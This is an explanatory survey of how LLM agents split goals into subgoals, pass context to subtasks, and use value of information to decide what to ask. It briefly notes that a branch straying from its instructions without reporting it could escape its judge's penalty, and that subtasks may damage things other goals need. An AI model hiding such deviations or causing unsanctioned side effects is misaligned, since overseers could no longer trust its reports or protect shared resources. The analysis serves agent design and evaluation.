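The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and other models of that period, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. In an auction of 15 items against three GPT-3.5 bidders, GPT-3.5's skill rating was 27.40 with SelfGoal and 22.85 with ReAct, the plain loop of reasoning and acting. With GPT-4, SelfGoal scored 39.02 and the best alternative 38.98, which is no real difference. SelfGoal also used about five times as much computation as the baseline.

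One of the goal trees that Yang and colleagues published shows how splitting a goal can go wrong. In their public goods game, five players privately decide how many tokens to put into a pot, which is then doubled and shared equally. A player gets back 0.4 of each token they contribute and loses the other 0.6. The agent's goal was to finish with as many tokens as possible, yet the first branch of its tree is "Maximizing Contribution", which works against that goal. Further down, the tree includes "Form Alliances" and "Establish Communication", and the label "Long-term Planning" appears seven times.

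The first branch looks like a mistake about the game. The irrelevant subgoals further down may have another cause. The prompt for splitting a subgoal includes the scenario and that subgoal but not the main goal, so a subgoal ten levels down can fit its parent well and have little to do with the main goal. The selection prompt does include the main goal, so the model can skip bad subgoals. That may be why GPT-4 agents using SelfGoal still contributed fewer tokens than those using any of the four other methods.

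### Rewarding an agent for reaching milestones

Subgoals can also help during training. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) first looked at how agents failed on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 web tasks on a shop, the shop's administration pages, a map, Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in 48.4% of its attempts, typically repeating the same few actions.

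The first remedy was a checklist that the agent used as it worked. For the task of reviewing a to-do list on GitLab and opening the first item, the subgoals were to log in, go to the list, review it and open the first item. Before each action, the model looked back over its trajectory and marked which subgoals it had completed, for example [1, 1, 0, 0] if it had completed the first two. The checklist raised Gemini's success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%. The share of attempts that got stuck fell to 39.9%, but the share in which the agent stopped with a wrong answer rose from 9.5% to 12.0%.

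The second remedy, MiRA, uses subgoals in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on the rewards its attempts receive. Web tasks usually give one reward at the end, depending on whether the attempt succeeded, so the model gets little indication of which actions helped. MiRA adds a small reward for progress toward the next subgoal.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the subgoals and checked which ones each recorded attempt had reached. A program then turned these checks into a progress score between 0 and 1. Take a successful attempt of nine steps with three subgoals, where the agent reaches the first at step 2 and the second at step 4. Progress is 1/3 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 4, then rises evenly to 1 at the end, so at step 7 it is about 0.87. A second model, the potential critic, learned to estimate this score from the actions so far and the current page. During training, the reward at each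 step was

r′ = r + α[P(s′, g) − P(s, g)]

Here r is the ordinary reward for finishing the task, P is the estimated progress toward goal g, s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, and α sets the weight given to progress. Because the formula rewards the change in progress, an agent can't gain by undoing a milestone and reaching it again. If the method of estimating P stays fixed and the rewards aren't discounted over time, the progress rewards for a whole attempt add up to α times the final progress minus the initial progress. MiRA doesn't meet the exact conditions under which such rewards provably leave the best strategy unchanged, so as a safeguard, a separate critic learns only from whether the whole task succeeded.

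MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, a small open model from Google, from 6.4% to 43.0%, but its milestone rewards account for about 8 of those 36.6 percentage points. Training on demonstrations alone brought the model to 30.9%, and the same reinforcement learning without the potential critic brought it to about 35%.

How well the milestone rewards worked also depended on the rest of the method. When Wang and colleagues kept these rewards but replaced the rule for updating the model with a more common one, the success rate reached only about 33%.

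Eight points is still a useful gain, and it held up in a comparison with WebRL, an earlier training method that took the same Gemma model to 35.1%. Part of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge of how to divide web tasks, since that larger model wrote and checked the subgoals. But Gemma scored well above the 32.1% that Gemini reached with the checklist, so it did more than copy a better agent. The gains were largest on GitLab and the shop's administration pages, where tasks follow strict procedures. On the map tasks, MiRA did no better than WebRL.

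Wang and colleagues also checked whether completing the subgoals meant completing the task. Attempts that reached every subgoal succeeded at the task 79% of the time. Only 60% of successful attempts reached every subgoal, because agents sometimes found another way to complete the task. The fraction of subgoals reached was still a good sign of success. Given one successful and one failed attempt chosen at random, the successful one has the higher fraction about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

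A list of subgoals like this is a decent way to measure progress, but it doesn't define the goal well. An agent that treats it as the definition will sometimes insist on an unnecessary step, and in about one case in five it will stop after completing every subgoal without completing the task. After MiRA training, the agent got stuck less often but stopped with a wrong answer more often, at about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in all the agents they trained, which they attribute to how heavily training rewards successful endings.

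### What a parent task passes down and gets back

A subtask can produce far more text than its parent task needs. The workshop agent might read thirty web pages to list three possible rooms. Many systems therefore run the subtask in a separate working context and return only the result. The parent agent then has to decide which information the subtask needs, because the subtask has no access to the parent's context.

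If a subtask is described only as "rooms in the city", the agent working on it won't know to check for step-free access. The agent needs the objective, the test for being done, the facts already established and the limits it has to respect. Its report needs more than a list of three names. It should also include where the facts came from, what the agent failed to find out and anything that affects other subgoals. For example, a venue's ban on outside caterers doesn't matter for listing rooms, but it could decide the lunch order.

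The simplest arrangement keeps one agent and shortens its history whenever a subgoal ends. According to Zou and colleagues, HiAgent, a system from ACL 2025, treats each subgoal as a chunk of working memory and compresses the trajectory once the subgoal is complete. ProLoop adds retention cues, which are notes the planner writes when it sets a subgoal about what later subgoals might need. A language model uses the cue to summarize the trajectory afterwards. For example, a cue to check the catering rules would keep the ban in the summary. Because the planner writes the cue before it has seen anything, the summary may also include facts that nobody anticipated. Zou and colleagues report that ProLoop as a whole improved success by 12.94% and reduced interactions by 32.3% on household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation.

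*Branching and folding.* In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the model decide when a subtask starts and ends. The model calls branch(description, prompt) to open a subtask with its own instructions, and return(message) to end it. The return call deletes the subtask's intermediate steps from the working context and leaves only the message. A branch starts with everything in the main thread, including the user's question, so the model doesn't have to guess what to copy. In one example, four branches reduced 107,000 tokens of research to 6,000.

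Sun and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer didn't teach a model to use these tools well. The model did bulky work in the main thread, or it finished a subtask and then carried on with the next one in the same branch. They added penalties for each habit:

- If the main thread fills more than half of its limit, everything the model writes there gets a penalty of −1, except the turns that open a branch.
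- If a branch does work outside its instructions, everything the model writes in it gets −0.2. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, makes this judgement from the instructions and the returned message.
- A failed tool call gets −1.

They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, and tested it on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. The agent could use up to ten branches, and its working context held about 32,000 tokens at a time. The comparison below includes an agent that kept its whole trajectory in a context ten times as large.

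| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory, untrained | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Folding, untrained | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Whole trajectory, ordinary reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summary when full, ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with the penalties | 62.0% | 58.0% |

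Without training, folding did worse than keeping everything. After training, it did clearly better on the research questions and barely better on the programming tasks. Adding the penalties, the last step in the table, produced about eight more correct answers on each benchmark.

Their effect on behavior was larger. On the programming tasks, the share of branches that stayed within their instructions rose from 47.3% to 75.4%, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it to 41.9%. The main thread shrank from about 47,000 tokens to 9,000. The judge doesn't see what happened inside the branch, so a branch that strayed without mentioning it would probably escape the penalty.

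*Typed returns.* *HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates the parent from the subtask more strictly. A planner holds the user's question and a memory of completed milestones, verified facts and open gaps. When it needs something from a search, it writes a directive for an executor. The executor receives only the directive, its standing instructions and some notes on using the tools, not the user's question. A filter removes from each search result whatever seems irrelevant to the directive. The executor then fills in a form with its findings, evidence, sources, status and gaps, and the program discards everything else.

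The status and gaps fields let the planner distinguish a search that found nothing from one that never finished. For harder analysis, HyMem can open a separate reasoning session, which also gets the planner's memories and recent history. The session returns its conclusion with supporting facts, sources, a confidence estimate and any assumptions it made.

With DeepSeek-V4, HyMem answered 66.7% of questions on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 61.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. ReAct scored 56.6% on both. On the hardest third of BrowseComp-Plus, HyMem raised the score from 14% to 30%, but on the easy questions the score fell from 94% to 90%. When Wang and colleagues removed the planner's memories, the BrowseComp-Plus score dropped by nine points, so keeping the planner's context clean wasn't enough by itself.

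The form only helps if the model can fill it in reliably. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, HyMem scored 25.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, below ReAct's 32.0%. On GAIA, however, HyMem raised the same model's score from 11.8% to 33.0%. The HyMem paper attributes the mixed result to how well a model follows structured instructions.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what information to pass down with a subgoal. A skill package is a folder of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. An agent can load the instructions into its own context, or it can start a subagent, which is a separate run of a model with a fresh context. The subagent receives the package's instructions and whatever task and input information the main agent writes for it, and it returns only its final message.

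Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared loading a skill's instructions with using subagents on 64 long tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark. With the benchmark's own skill packages, loading the instructions matched or beat subagents for every model. Few of those packages specify what input the job needs or what it should produce, so the researchers made new ones that do. One of them turns a security scanner's output into a table. Its description specifies the inputs, which are the location of the scanner's report, the severity filter and the table's columns, and the output, which is a list of records with eight named fields. With the new packages, subagents did better than loading the instructions, especially for smaller models.

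They compare such a contract to an option, a concept from reinforcement learning. An option consists of the situations in which an agent may start a skill, a policy for carrying it out and a condition for stopping. The input contract corresponds to the starting situations and the output contract to the stopping condition. From the two contracts, the parent can see what information a subgoal needs and when it is done, as the agent could from the workshop table.

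The new packages also differed in content. A coding agent wrote them from successful attempts at the same tasks, and they contain step-by-step procedures as well as contracts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the contracts. But each comparison between loading and delegating used the same package for both, and the better option switched when the packages changed. This is good evidence that the wording of a handover affects whether delegating works better than loading.

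For the stronger models, using subagents shortened the longest single context on more than 80% of tasks but substantially increased the total number of tokens, because the parent has to repeat information it already holds. The advantage of subagents grew when Piriyakulkij and colleagues filled the starting context with descriptions of unneeded tools. An agent with a short task and an uncluttered context has less to gain from delegating.

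### Why relevance to a subgoal is not relevance to the goal

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. There is no cocoa in the cupboard, so getting some becomes a subgoal. This person wouldn't care if the oven melted after the cake was finished, but if it melts while they are getting the cocoa, they will have the cocoa and no way to bake the cake. The subgoal therefore has unstated conditions, such as leaving the oven in working order.

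These conditions change which information is relevant. Suppose the baker notices a plastic tray in the hot oven on the way out to buy cocoa. The tray doesn't affect the route to the shop, so an agent that judged observations only by the active subgoal would ignore it, even though it matters more to the overall goal than anything else in the kitchen.

A classical planner that searches backward catches such conflicts with its consistency test, as with the address lookup that closed the template. The test works because someone has listed every effect of every action. An agent without that list has to work out what its subtasks might damage, and how well it can do this depends on the information each subtask is given.

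| Design | What the subtask sees | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Context-Folding (Sun and colleagues) | the user's question, the main thread, its instructions | one message |
| HyMem's executor (Wang and colleagues) | a directive and notes on tools | findings, evidence, sources, status, gaps |
| Subagents (Piriyakulkij and colleagues) | its task, the input information, the skill's instructions | one message |
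| ProLoop (Zou and colleagues) | the goal, summaries of earlier subgoals, the active subgoal | a summary guided by cues |

HyMem's executor is the most likely to miss a constraint from the larger goal. If the directive is to get cocoa, the executor isn't told about the cake, and the filter would remove the plastic tray as irrelevant to getting cocoa. A subagent has the same problem unless the main agent includes the constraint in its input. An input contract helps if it requires constraints as well as data, but whoever writes a reusable skill can't foresee the constraints of every task that will use it.

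A Context-Folding branch can see the whole main thread, so it has the information to work out that the oven matters. But the penalty for leaving the subtask's scope only concerns what the branch sets out to do, and a branch can stay within that scope and still cause damage. The penalty might even discourage it from turning the oven off, since that isn't part of getting cocoa.

ProLoop's robot has the overall goal too, but its monitor checks only the conditions of the active subgoal. If the robot broke the microwave while fetching a mug, that would not violate any of the conditions for holding the mug, and the monitor could mark the subgoal as complete.

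The benchmark scores above give little evidence about this weakness. GAIA and BrowseComp-Plus are question-answering benchmarks, and a search that goes wrong seldom ruins anything the next search needs. Programming is riskier, because a change that fixes one function can break another. SWE-Bench Verified tests the finished code, but its success rate doesn't separate these failures from others. Delegation looks safer in these results than it would in work where subtasks share money, files or equipment.

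An agent can recover some of the missing constraints from its own goal tree. Before it starts a subtask, it can check what the other open subgoals need and pass down anything the subtask could use up or damage. For the workshop, booking a room could use up the lunch money, so the instruction might be to spend at most $2,200 and not to sign a contract that bans outside caterers. The agent can leave out the guests' names and addresses, because booking a room won't change them.

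Including the user's exact request in a subtask's instructions usually adds little text compared with the pages the subtask reads, and it preserves any limits that the parent agent may have dropped when it rephrased the job. An agent can also lose those limits from its own context over a long task.

The return message needs a matching change, because HyMem's form has fields for what the executor found and failed to find, but none for what it changed. Another field could list anything the executor spent, altered or promised, along with surprising observations that didn't fit its instructions. Before closing the subgoal, the parent can compare that list with what the open subgoals still need, and rerun the tests for any closed subgoals that the changes might have undone. This uses extra tokens and depends on the executor noticing its own side effects.

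None of this helps if the tree leaves out a need. A model that never wrote down "working oven" can't pass that need on or check it. To guard against such omissions, the parent can set a general rule, such as requiring a subtask to ask before it deletes or signs anything or spends shared money. The subtask will sometimes interrupt the parent over a harmless purchase, but the rule can also protect things that nobody thought to list.

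## Measuring what information is worth and deciding what to find out

A goal tree can list what each subgoal needs to know, but an agent can rarely find out everything on the list, because every search takes time and fills the working context, and every question takes up someone's attention. The agent has to decide which facts are worth finding out before it knows what they are. Decision theorists had a method for this by the 1960s, and several recent systems apply it to language models.

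### The value of information

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the value of information to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). In slightly simplified notation, the expected gain from asking question q before choosing is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

Here y is a possible answer, p(y) is its probability and a is an action. EU is expected utility, the average payoff of an action, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The first term is the expected utility of the best action for each answer, averaged over all the answers. The second term is the expected utility of the best action the agent could take now.

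Suppose an agent has to release a new version of a program. If someone has changed the database since the last release, deploying will break things. The agent could avoid the risk by migrating the database first, which is slower but works either way. The agent estimates a 20% chance that the database has changed.

| Choice | Unchanged (80%) | Changed (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | −200 | 40 |
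| Migrate first | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Find out, then choose | 100 | 60 | 92 |

Without further information, the agent should migrate, which is worth 60. If it learns the state of the database first, it can deploy when nothing has changed and migrate otherwise, which is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. Learning the state is therefore worth 92 − 60 = 32. The agent should check if the time and money needed are worth less than that. Otherwise, it should migrate without checking.

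A less reliable check is worth less. If the check is right 90% of the time, the agent will sometimes deploy onto a changed database, and the check's value falls to 23.6. If it is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing. An "unchanged" result would lower the agent's estimate of the chance that the database has changed, but not enough to make deploying better than migrating, so the agent would migrate whatever the result.

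Information can't have a negative expected value for an agent that uses it properly, leaving aside the resources needed to get it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this well-known result. Roughly, the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, so the answer can only add options. The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and that asking changes nothing except what it knows. Asking gains an agent nothing if it will take the same action whatever it hears.

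### Information gain

Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty from learning something, whether or not it affects a choice. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Learning whether the database has changed removes 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Learning how a fair coin landed removes 1 bit, because both results were equally likely. That bit has no value if none of the agent's actions depends on the coin, but an agent that ranked facts by information gain would still check the coin before the database.

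The two measures can also peak at different probabilities for a single fact. In the release example, uncertainty is greatest when the chance of a change is 50%. Finding out would then remove one bit but be worth only 20, because the agent would very likely migrate anyway. The value is highest when the chance is about 13%, where deploying and migrating look equally good. Finding out would then be worth nearly 35, although it would remove only 0.57 bits. An agent gains most from information when it is close to switching between two actions and has a lot to lose by choosing wrongly.

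Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal when asking carries no penalty and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth, rather than its success at the task. Ranking questions by information gain therefore treats certainty as the goal, which is reasonable for an agent whose job is to identify something and less so for one that has to act.

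### Facts that matter only together

A fact can be worthless alone but valuable in combination with another. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct answer, and the correct answer is "yes" if two fair bits differ and "no" if they match (their exclusive-or). If the agent knows neither bit, it is right half the time. Learning one bit doesn't help, because the other is still equally likely to match or differ. Learning both raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1, so the pair is worth 0.5 even though each bit alone is worth zero. Measuring each bit's information gain separately also misses the pair's value, because one bit alone gives no information about the answer.

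An agent that considers one question at a time would ask nothing here. If looking up each bit reduced its payoff by 0.1, neither lookup would seem worthwhile on its own, although looking up both would bring a net gain of 0.3.

The opposite also happens. If two logs both record changes to the database, reading either one is worth 32, but reading both is also worth only 32. In principle, an agent could avoid both mistakes by valuing every combination of facts, but twenty facts have over a million combinations. Backward tracing can help with the first mistake. If the goal tree shows that an answer depends on both bits, the agent can value them together.

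### How much of its own goal an agent needs

An agent's information about its goal can be more or less relevant too. If a robot has to reach one of 64 equally likely rooms, it takes 6 bits to specify the room. The robot needs only one of those bits to choose a turn at a junction with half the rooms on each side, and none in a corridor that leads only one way.

Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, turned this into a general measure called relevant goal information. They looked for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that solves

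min [ I(G; A | S) − β E(U) ]

G is the goal, A the action and S the agent's current state. I(G; A | S) is the number of bits about the goal that the action depends on, averaged over states. E(U) is expected utility, and β sets how much weight expected utility gets relative to the amount of goal information used. When β is very large, the agent acts optimally and uses only as many bits about the goal as that requires. Like information gain, I(G; A | S) is measured in bits, but it excludes details of the goal that don't affect the action.

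They applied it to a grid of six rooms in which any free cell of a room could be the goal. The agent could get close to 90% of the maximum utility with as little as half the goal information that the best policy used. It needed the most goal information in central cells, where the goal could be in any direction, and in front of doorways, where it had to decide whether to go through. It often needed less in the doorway itself, where only two moves were useful.

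The figures describe what the agent uses at one step, so it should not delete the rest of the goal. A robot that kept only the bit for the first junction would not know which way to turn at the second. Van Dijk and colleagues also tracked how the needed information changes along a route. Before a doorway, the agent needs to know whether its goal is in the next room. Once inside, it only needs to know where in the room to go. An agent with a goal tree can likewise keep just the part for the current step in view, provided it can still look up the rest.

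### Acting only to learn

Some facts can't be had by asking. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, discuss epistemic actions, a term that the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio used in 1994 for actions that uncover information or make it easier to use. Turning a whole Rubik's Cube around to see its back is an epistemic action. Twisting one of its faces is a pragmatic action, because it changes the puzzle. Liu and colleagues divide epistemic actions into three kinds:

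- Acquiring gets evidence the agent doesn't have, for instance by searching or asking a question.
- Transforming puts evidence it already has into a more useful form, for instance by sorting alternatives or drawing a diagram.
- Probing creates evidence that didn't exist before, for instance by building a circuit to test whether a material conducts electricity.

The value of information depends on the agent as well as on the facts. For the release, the agent could read the database's change log, compare the old and new table definitions line by line, or try the deployment on a copy. Comparing the definitions adds no new facts, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from it, but a language model could gain a lot because it might otherwise overlook a renamed column in two long files.

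The usual rule for choosing among these actions is to take the one with the highest net expected value, or to commit now if none is worth taking. Liu and colleagues point out that the rule can only rank actions that the agent's tools make possible. An agent with only a search tool can't try the deployment on a copy, even if it can estimate perfectly what that would be worth. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often agents fail for this reason.

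### Do agents ask about the facts that matter?

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether agents ask for the facts their plans depend on. The benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, scheduling jobs and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and a set of records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has current facts that are missing from the records, such as a broken-down truck or a lapsed certificate.

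The agent can question the operator and use a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully specified problem. The operator sends at most 15 messages. It answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't ask "any other constraints?" and get everything at once. The main score is based on the agent's first plan. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it twice.

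*Measuring each hidden fact.* Since each task is an optimization problem, a solver can calculate how much each fact matters. Tang and colleagues use minimax regret, which they credit to Leonard Savage's work of 1951:

Δ(h, S) = min max { loss(x, S), loss(x, S + h) }

Here h is the hidden fact and S is the set of other hidden facts that the agent knows. For each plan x, the formula takes the larger of two losses, one if h holds and one if it doesn't, then picks the plan that minimizes this larger loss. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent doesn't need to ask.

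In the release example, migrating gives up 40% of the best result if the database is unchanged and nothing if it has changed. Deploying could lose everything, so migrating is the safest plan, and the regret is 0.4. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on how likely the change is. If the chance were one in a thousand, the value of checking would fall from 32 to 0.26, but the regret would still be 0.4.

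Tang and colleagues calculate each regret twice, once for an agent that knows only the records and once for an agent that also knows every other hidden fact. A task in which two vehicles give door-to-door rides shows why both calculations are needed.

| Hidden fact | Regret knowing only the records | Regret knowing all other hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
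| Rides have a 25-minute limit | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

The ride limit is a little like one of the exclusive-or bits, since it matters only once the other facts hold. The deadline for vehicle 1, by contrast, matters a great deal to an agent that knows nothing else but hardly at all to one that knows the other facts.

The deadline for vehicle 2 is a twin, Tang and colleagues' term for a fact that has the same form as a relevant one but doesn't change the best plan. The benchmark has 95 twins among its 235 hidden facts. An agent that asks about everything will learn twins as often as relevant facts, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn relevant facts more often.

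A fact can also change the result without changing the plan. In a candy-blending task, the best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 without today's glucose-syrup price, but the best blend is the same with either price. An agent that is missing only this fact therefore has a regret of zero. The maltose price changes the blend, and missing it gives a regret of 0.093. An agent that looked only for facts with a large effect on profit might ask about both prices.

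Tang and colleagues ran four models once on each task with a simulated operator. They also gave each model all the hidden facts at the start, to separate failures to ask from failures to plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that can't be carried out | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
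| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

All four models planned far better when they had the facts. On the easier tasks, they made almost no mistakes when told everything, so nearly all of their loss there came from facts they hadn't found out. The three models that regularly asked questions learned relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than those facts' twins. On 17 larger tasks, this preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there, more than its average, but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

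The comparison with twins slightly overstates how badly the models asked. A twin's regret is zero because of the value it turned out to have, which the agent doesn't know before asking. Vehicle 2 is due back at 10:40, for example, but a 9:00 return might have changed the plan, so a sensible agent would ask about some twins. The effect of withholding the facts is better evidence that the models asked badly, because it doesn't depend on judging any one question in hindsight.

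An agent could choose its questions better with the tools it already has. It could solve the problem from the records, then solve it twice more, once with vehicle 1 due back earlier and once with vehicle 2 due back earlier, and ask first about whichever deadline changes the plan most. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions this way but haven't tested it.

Revising rejected plans reduced the losses to between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, improved from 0.98 to 0.62, because an agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong and often what. Learning this way is wasteful if the agent has already sent out the drivers under its first plan.

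How much an agent learns from a rejection depends on who rejects its plan. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulator to match the people, and the adjusted version left out the fact in 48% of replies. The participants weren't experts in the planning tasks and had notes and hints, so real dispatchers might answer differently. Still, testing with an overly helpful simulated user would probably make an agent look better at recovering from wrong plans than it is.

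### When a question is worth asking

Dong and colleagues built an agent that uses the value of information to decide whether to ask the user another question or act. At each turn, a language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, the model predicts how the user would answer in each of those cases and works out how each possible answer would change the probabilities. The program calculates the value of the question and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is above zero.

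Many systems instead keep asking questions until the model's confidence passes a threshold. A threshold doesn't account for what is at stake. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two guessing games, each with a penalty of 0.05 per question. The reward for a correct answer was 1 for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a patient. In the animal game, the agent stopped after 8 questions, at 55% confidence, and guessed correctly. With a 90% threshold, it would have asked 17. In the medical game, confidence reached 90% after 9 questions, but the leading diagnosis was still wrong. Another question was still worth 0.70, so the agent continued, and it had the right diagnosis after 13 questions.

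These two games were hand-picked. Over the whole set, Dong and colleagues compared their method with alternatives they had tuned separately for each cost. The scores below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of ten animal games for every diagnosis, so a perfect score before costs would be 20.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
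| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The method did best at moderate costs. When the cost per question was very low, choosing questions carefully gained little. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40, slightly more than the method's 14.14. In an online shopping task with a cost of 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 without asking anything and 0.52 with the method. Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, a count that seems to include some near-ties like these. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need tuning for each task, although someone still has to set the cost.

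Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took a similar approach to requests with no fixed list of meanings. A typical request is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which is ambiguous because the 1947 film and the 1994 remake had different actors. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model propose five things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to each of five candidate questions and estimates how good the final answer would be after each reply.

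They also built REIGN, which is identical except that it pursues information gain, so the two measures can be compared fairly directly. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the best REVOIR setting scored 0.553 for correctness with 5.6 questions per conversation. REIGN's best score was 0.540 with 5.3 questions. When the researchers allowed longer messages without penalty, REIGN asked up to nine questions but its answers didn't improve. It kept reducing its uncertainty about what the user meant after doing so had stopped improving the answer.

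The difference in correctness is small, and other methods were competitive. Generating 20 responses and choosing among them by vote and a model's judgement scored 0.564, though it used more than three times as many tokens as any REVOIR setting. REVOIR had a clearer advantage in the number of interruptions.

The gap widened when the user could correct a wrong answer. An answer can then do the job of a question, because the user's reaction reveals what they meant. REVOIR includes this in its calculation. At the largest message allowance, it averaged 5.6 questions per conversation without corrections, and 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections when they were allowed. REIGN reached the highest score in this setting, 0.577 against REVOIR's 0.569, but needed 6.9 questions and corrections to REVOIR's 3.6. Relying on corrections suits a question about a film. If the action were deleting files, the correction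 would come too late, so the calculation would need a higher penalty for a wrong action.

In simulated cooking tasks with hidden user preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

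More reasoning didn't replace the calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini decided whether to ask, it asked very few questions at higher reasoning effort, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra effort to compose an answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers avoided the problem in another way, by listing who played Santa in each version of the film. With some reasoning, these answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalize length or answers to questions the user hadn't meant. Such a list resembles migrating the database first, because it works whatever the truth is and so makes it less valuable to find out the truth. This works for a question about actors, but an agent can't book every flight the user might want.

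### Paying search agents for information

Information gain can also serve as a reward in training. Like the web agents trained with MiRA, an agent that answers questions by searching usually has only a final reward to learn from. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for each search. Its system, InfoReasoner, samples several answers from the model with the retrieved text and several without it. It groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", and estimates each group's probability.

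The obvious reward would be the fall in entropy, but this can reward confident mistakes. Suppose the model is evenly split between a right and a wrong answer, and a misleading page moves it to 90% on the wrong one. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the search would earn a positive reward. Hu and colleagues instead use

r = log p(correct, with the text) − log p(correct, without it)

In the same example, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the reward is −1.6 (using natural logarithms). Calculating this reward requires the correct answer, which is available during training but not when the agent is in use.

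The reward is closer to the value of information than entropy is, because in question answering the payoff comes from giving the right answer. It still differs from the value of information, because raising the probability of the right answer from 60% to 90% earns a reward even if the agent would have given that answer anyway. The formula also doesn't penalize searching, although the rewards are averaged over the searches in an attempt, so an agent can't collect more just by searching more often.

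Starting from the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, InfoReasoner averaged 34.6% on seven question-answering benchmarks. Search-R1, a comparable system with a reward only for the final answer, averaged 30.1%. The results varied with the weight that Hu and colleagues gave to the search reward:

| Weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 29.9% | 32.7% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.0% |

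Every positive weight did better than none, which is decent evidence that the reward helps. Hu and colleagues conclude that too much weight is harmful, but the way the scores go up and down suggests a lot of noise, so the advantage at 0.6 may be partly luck.

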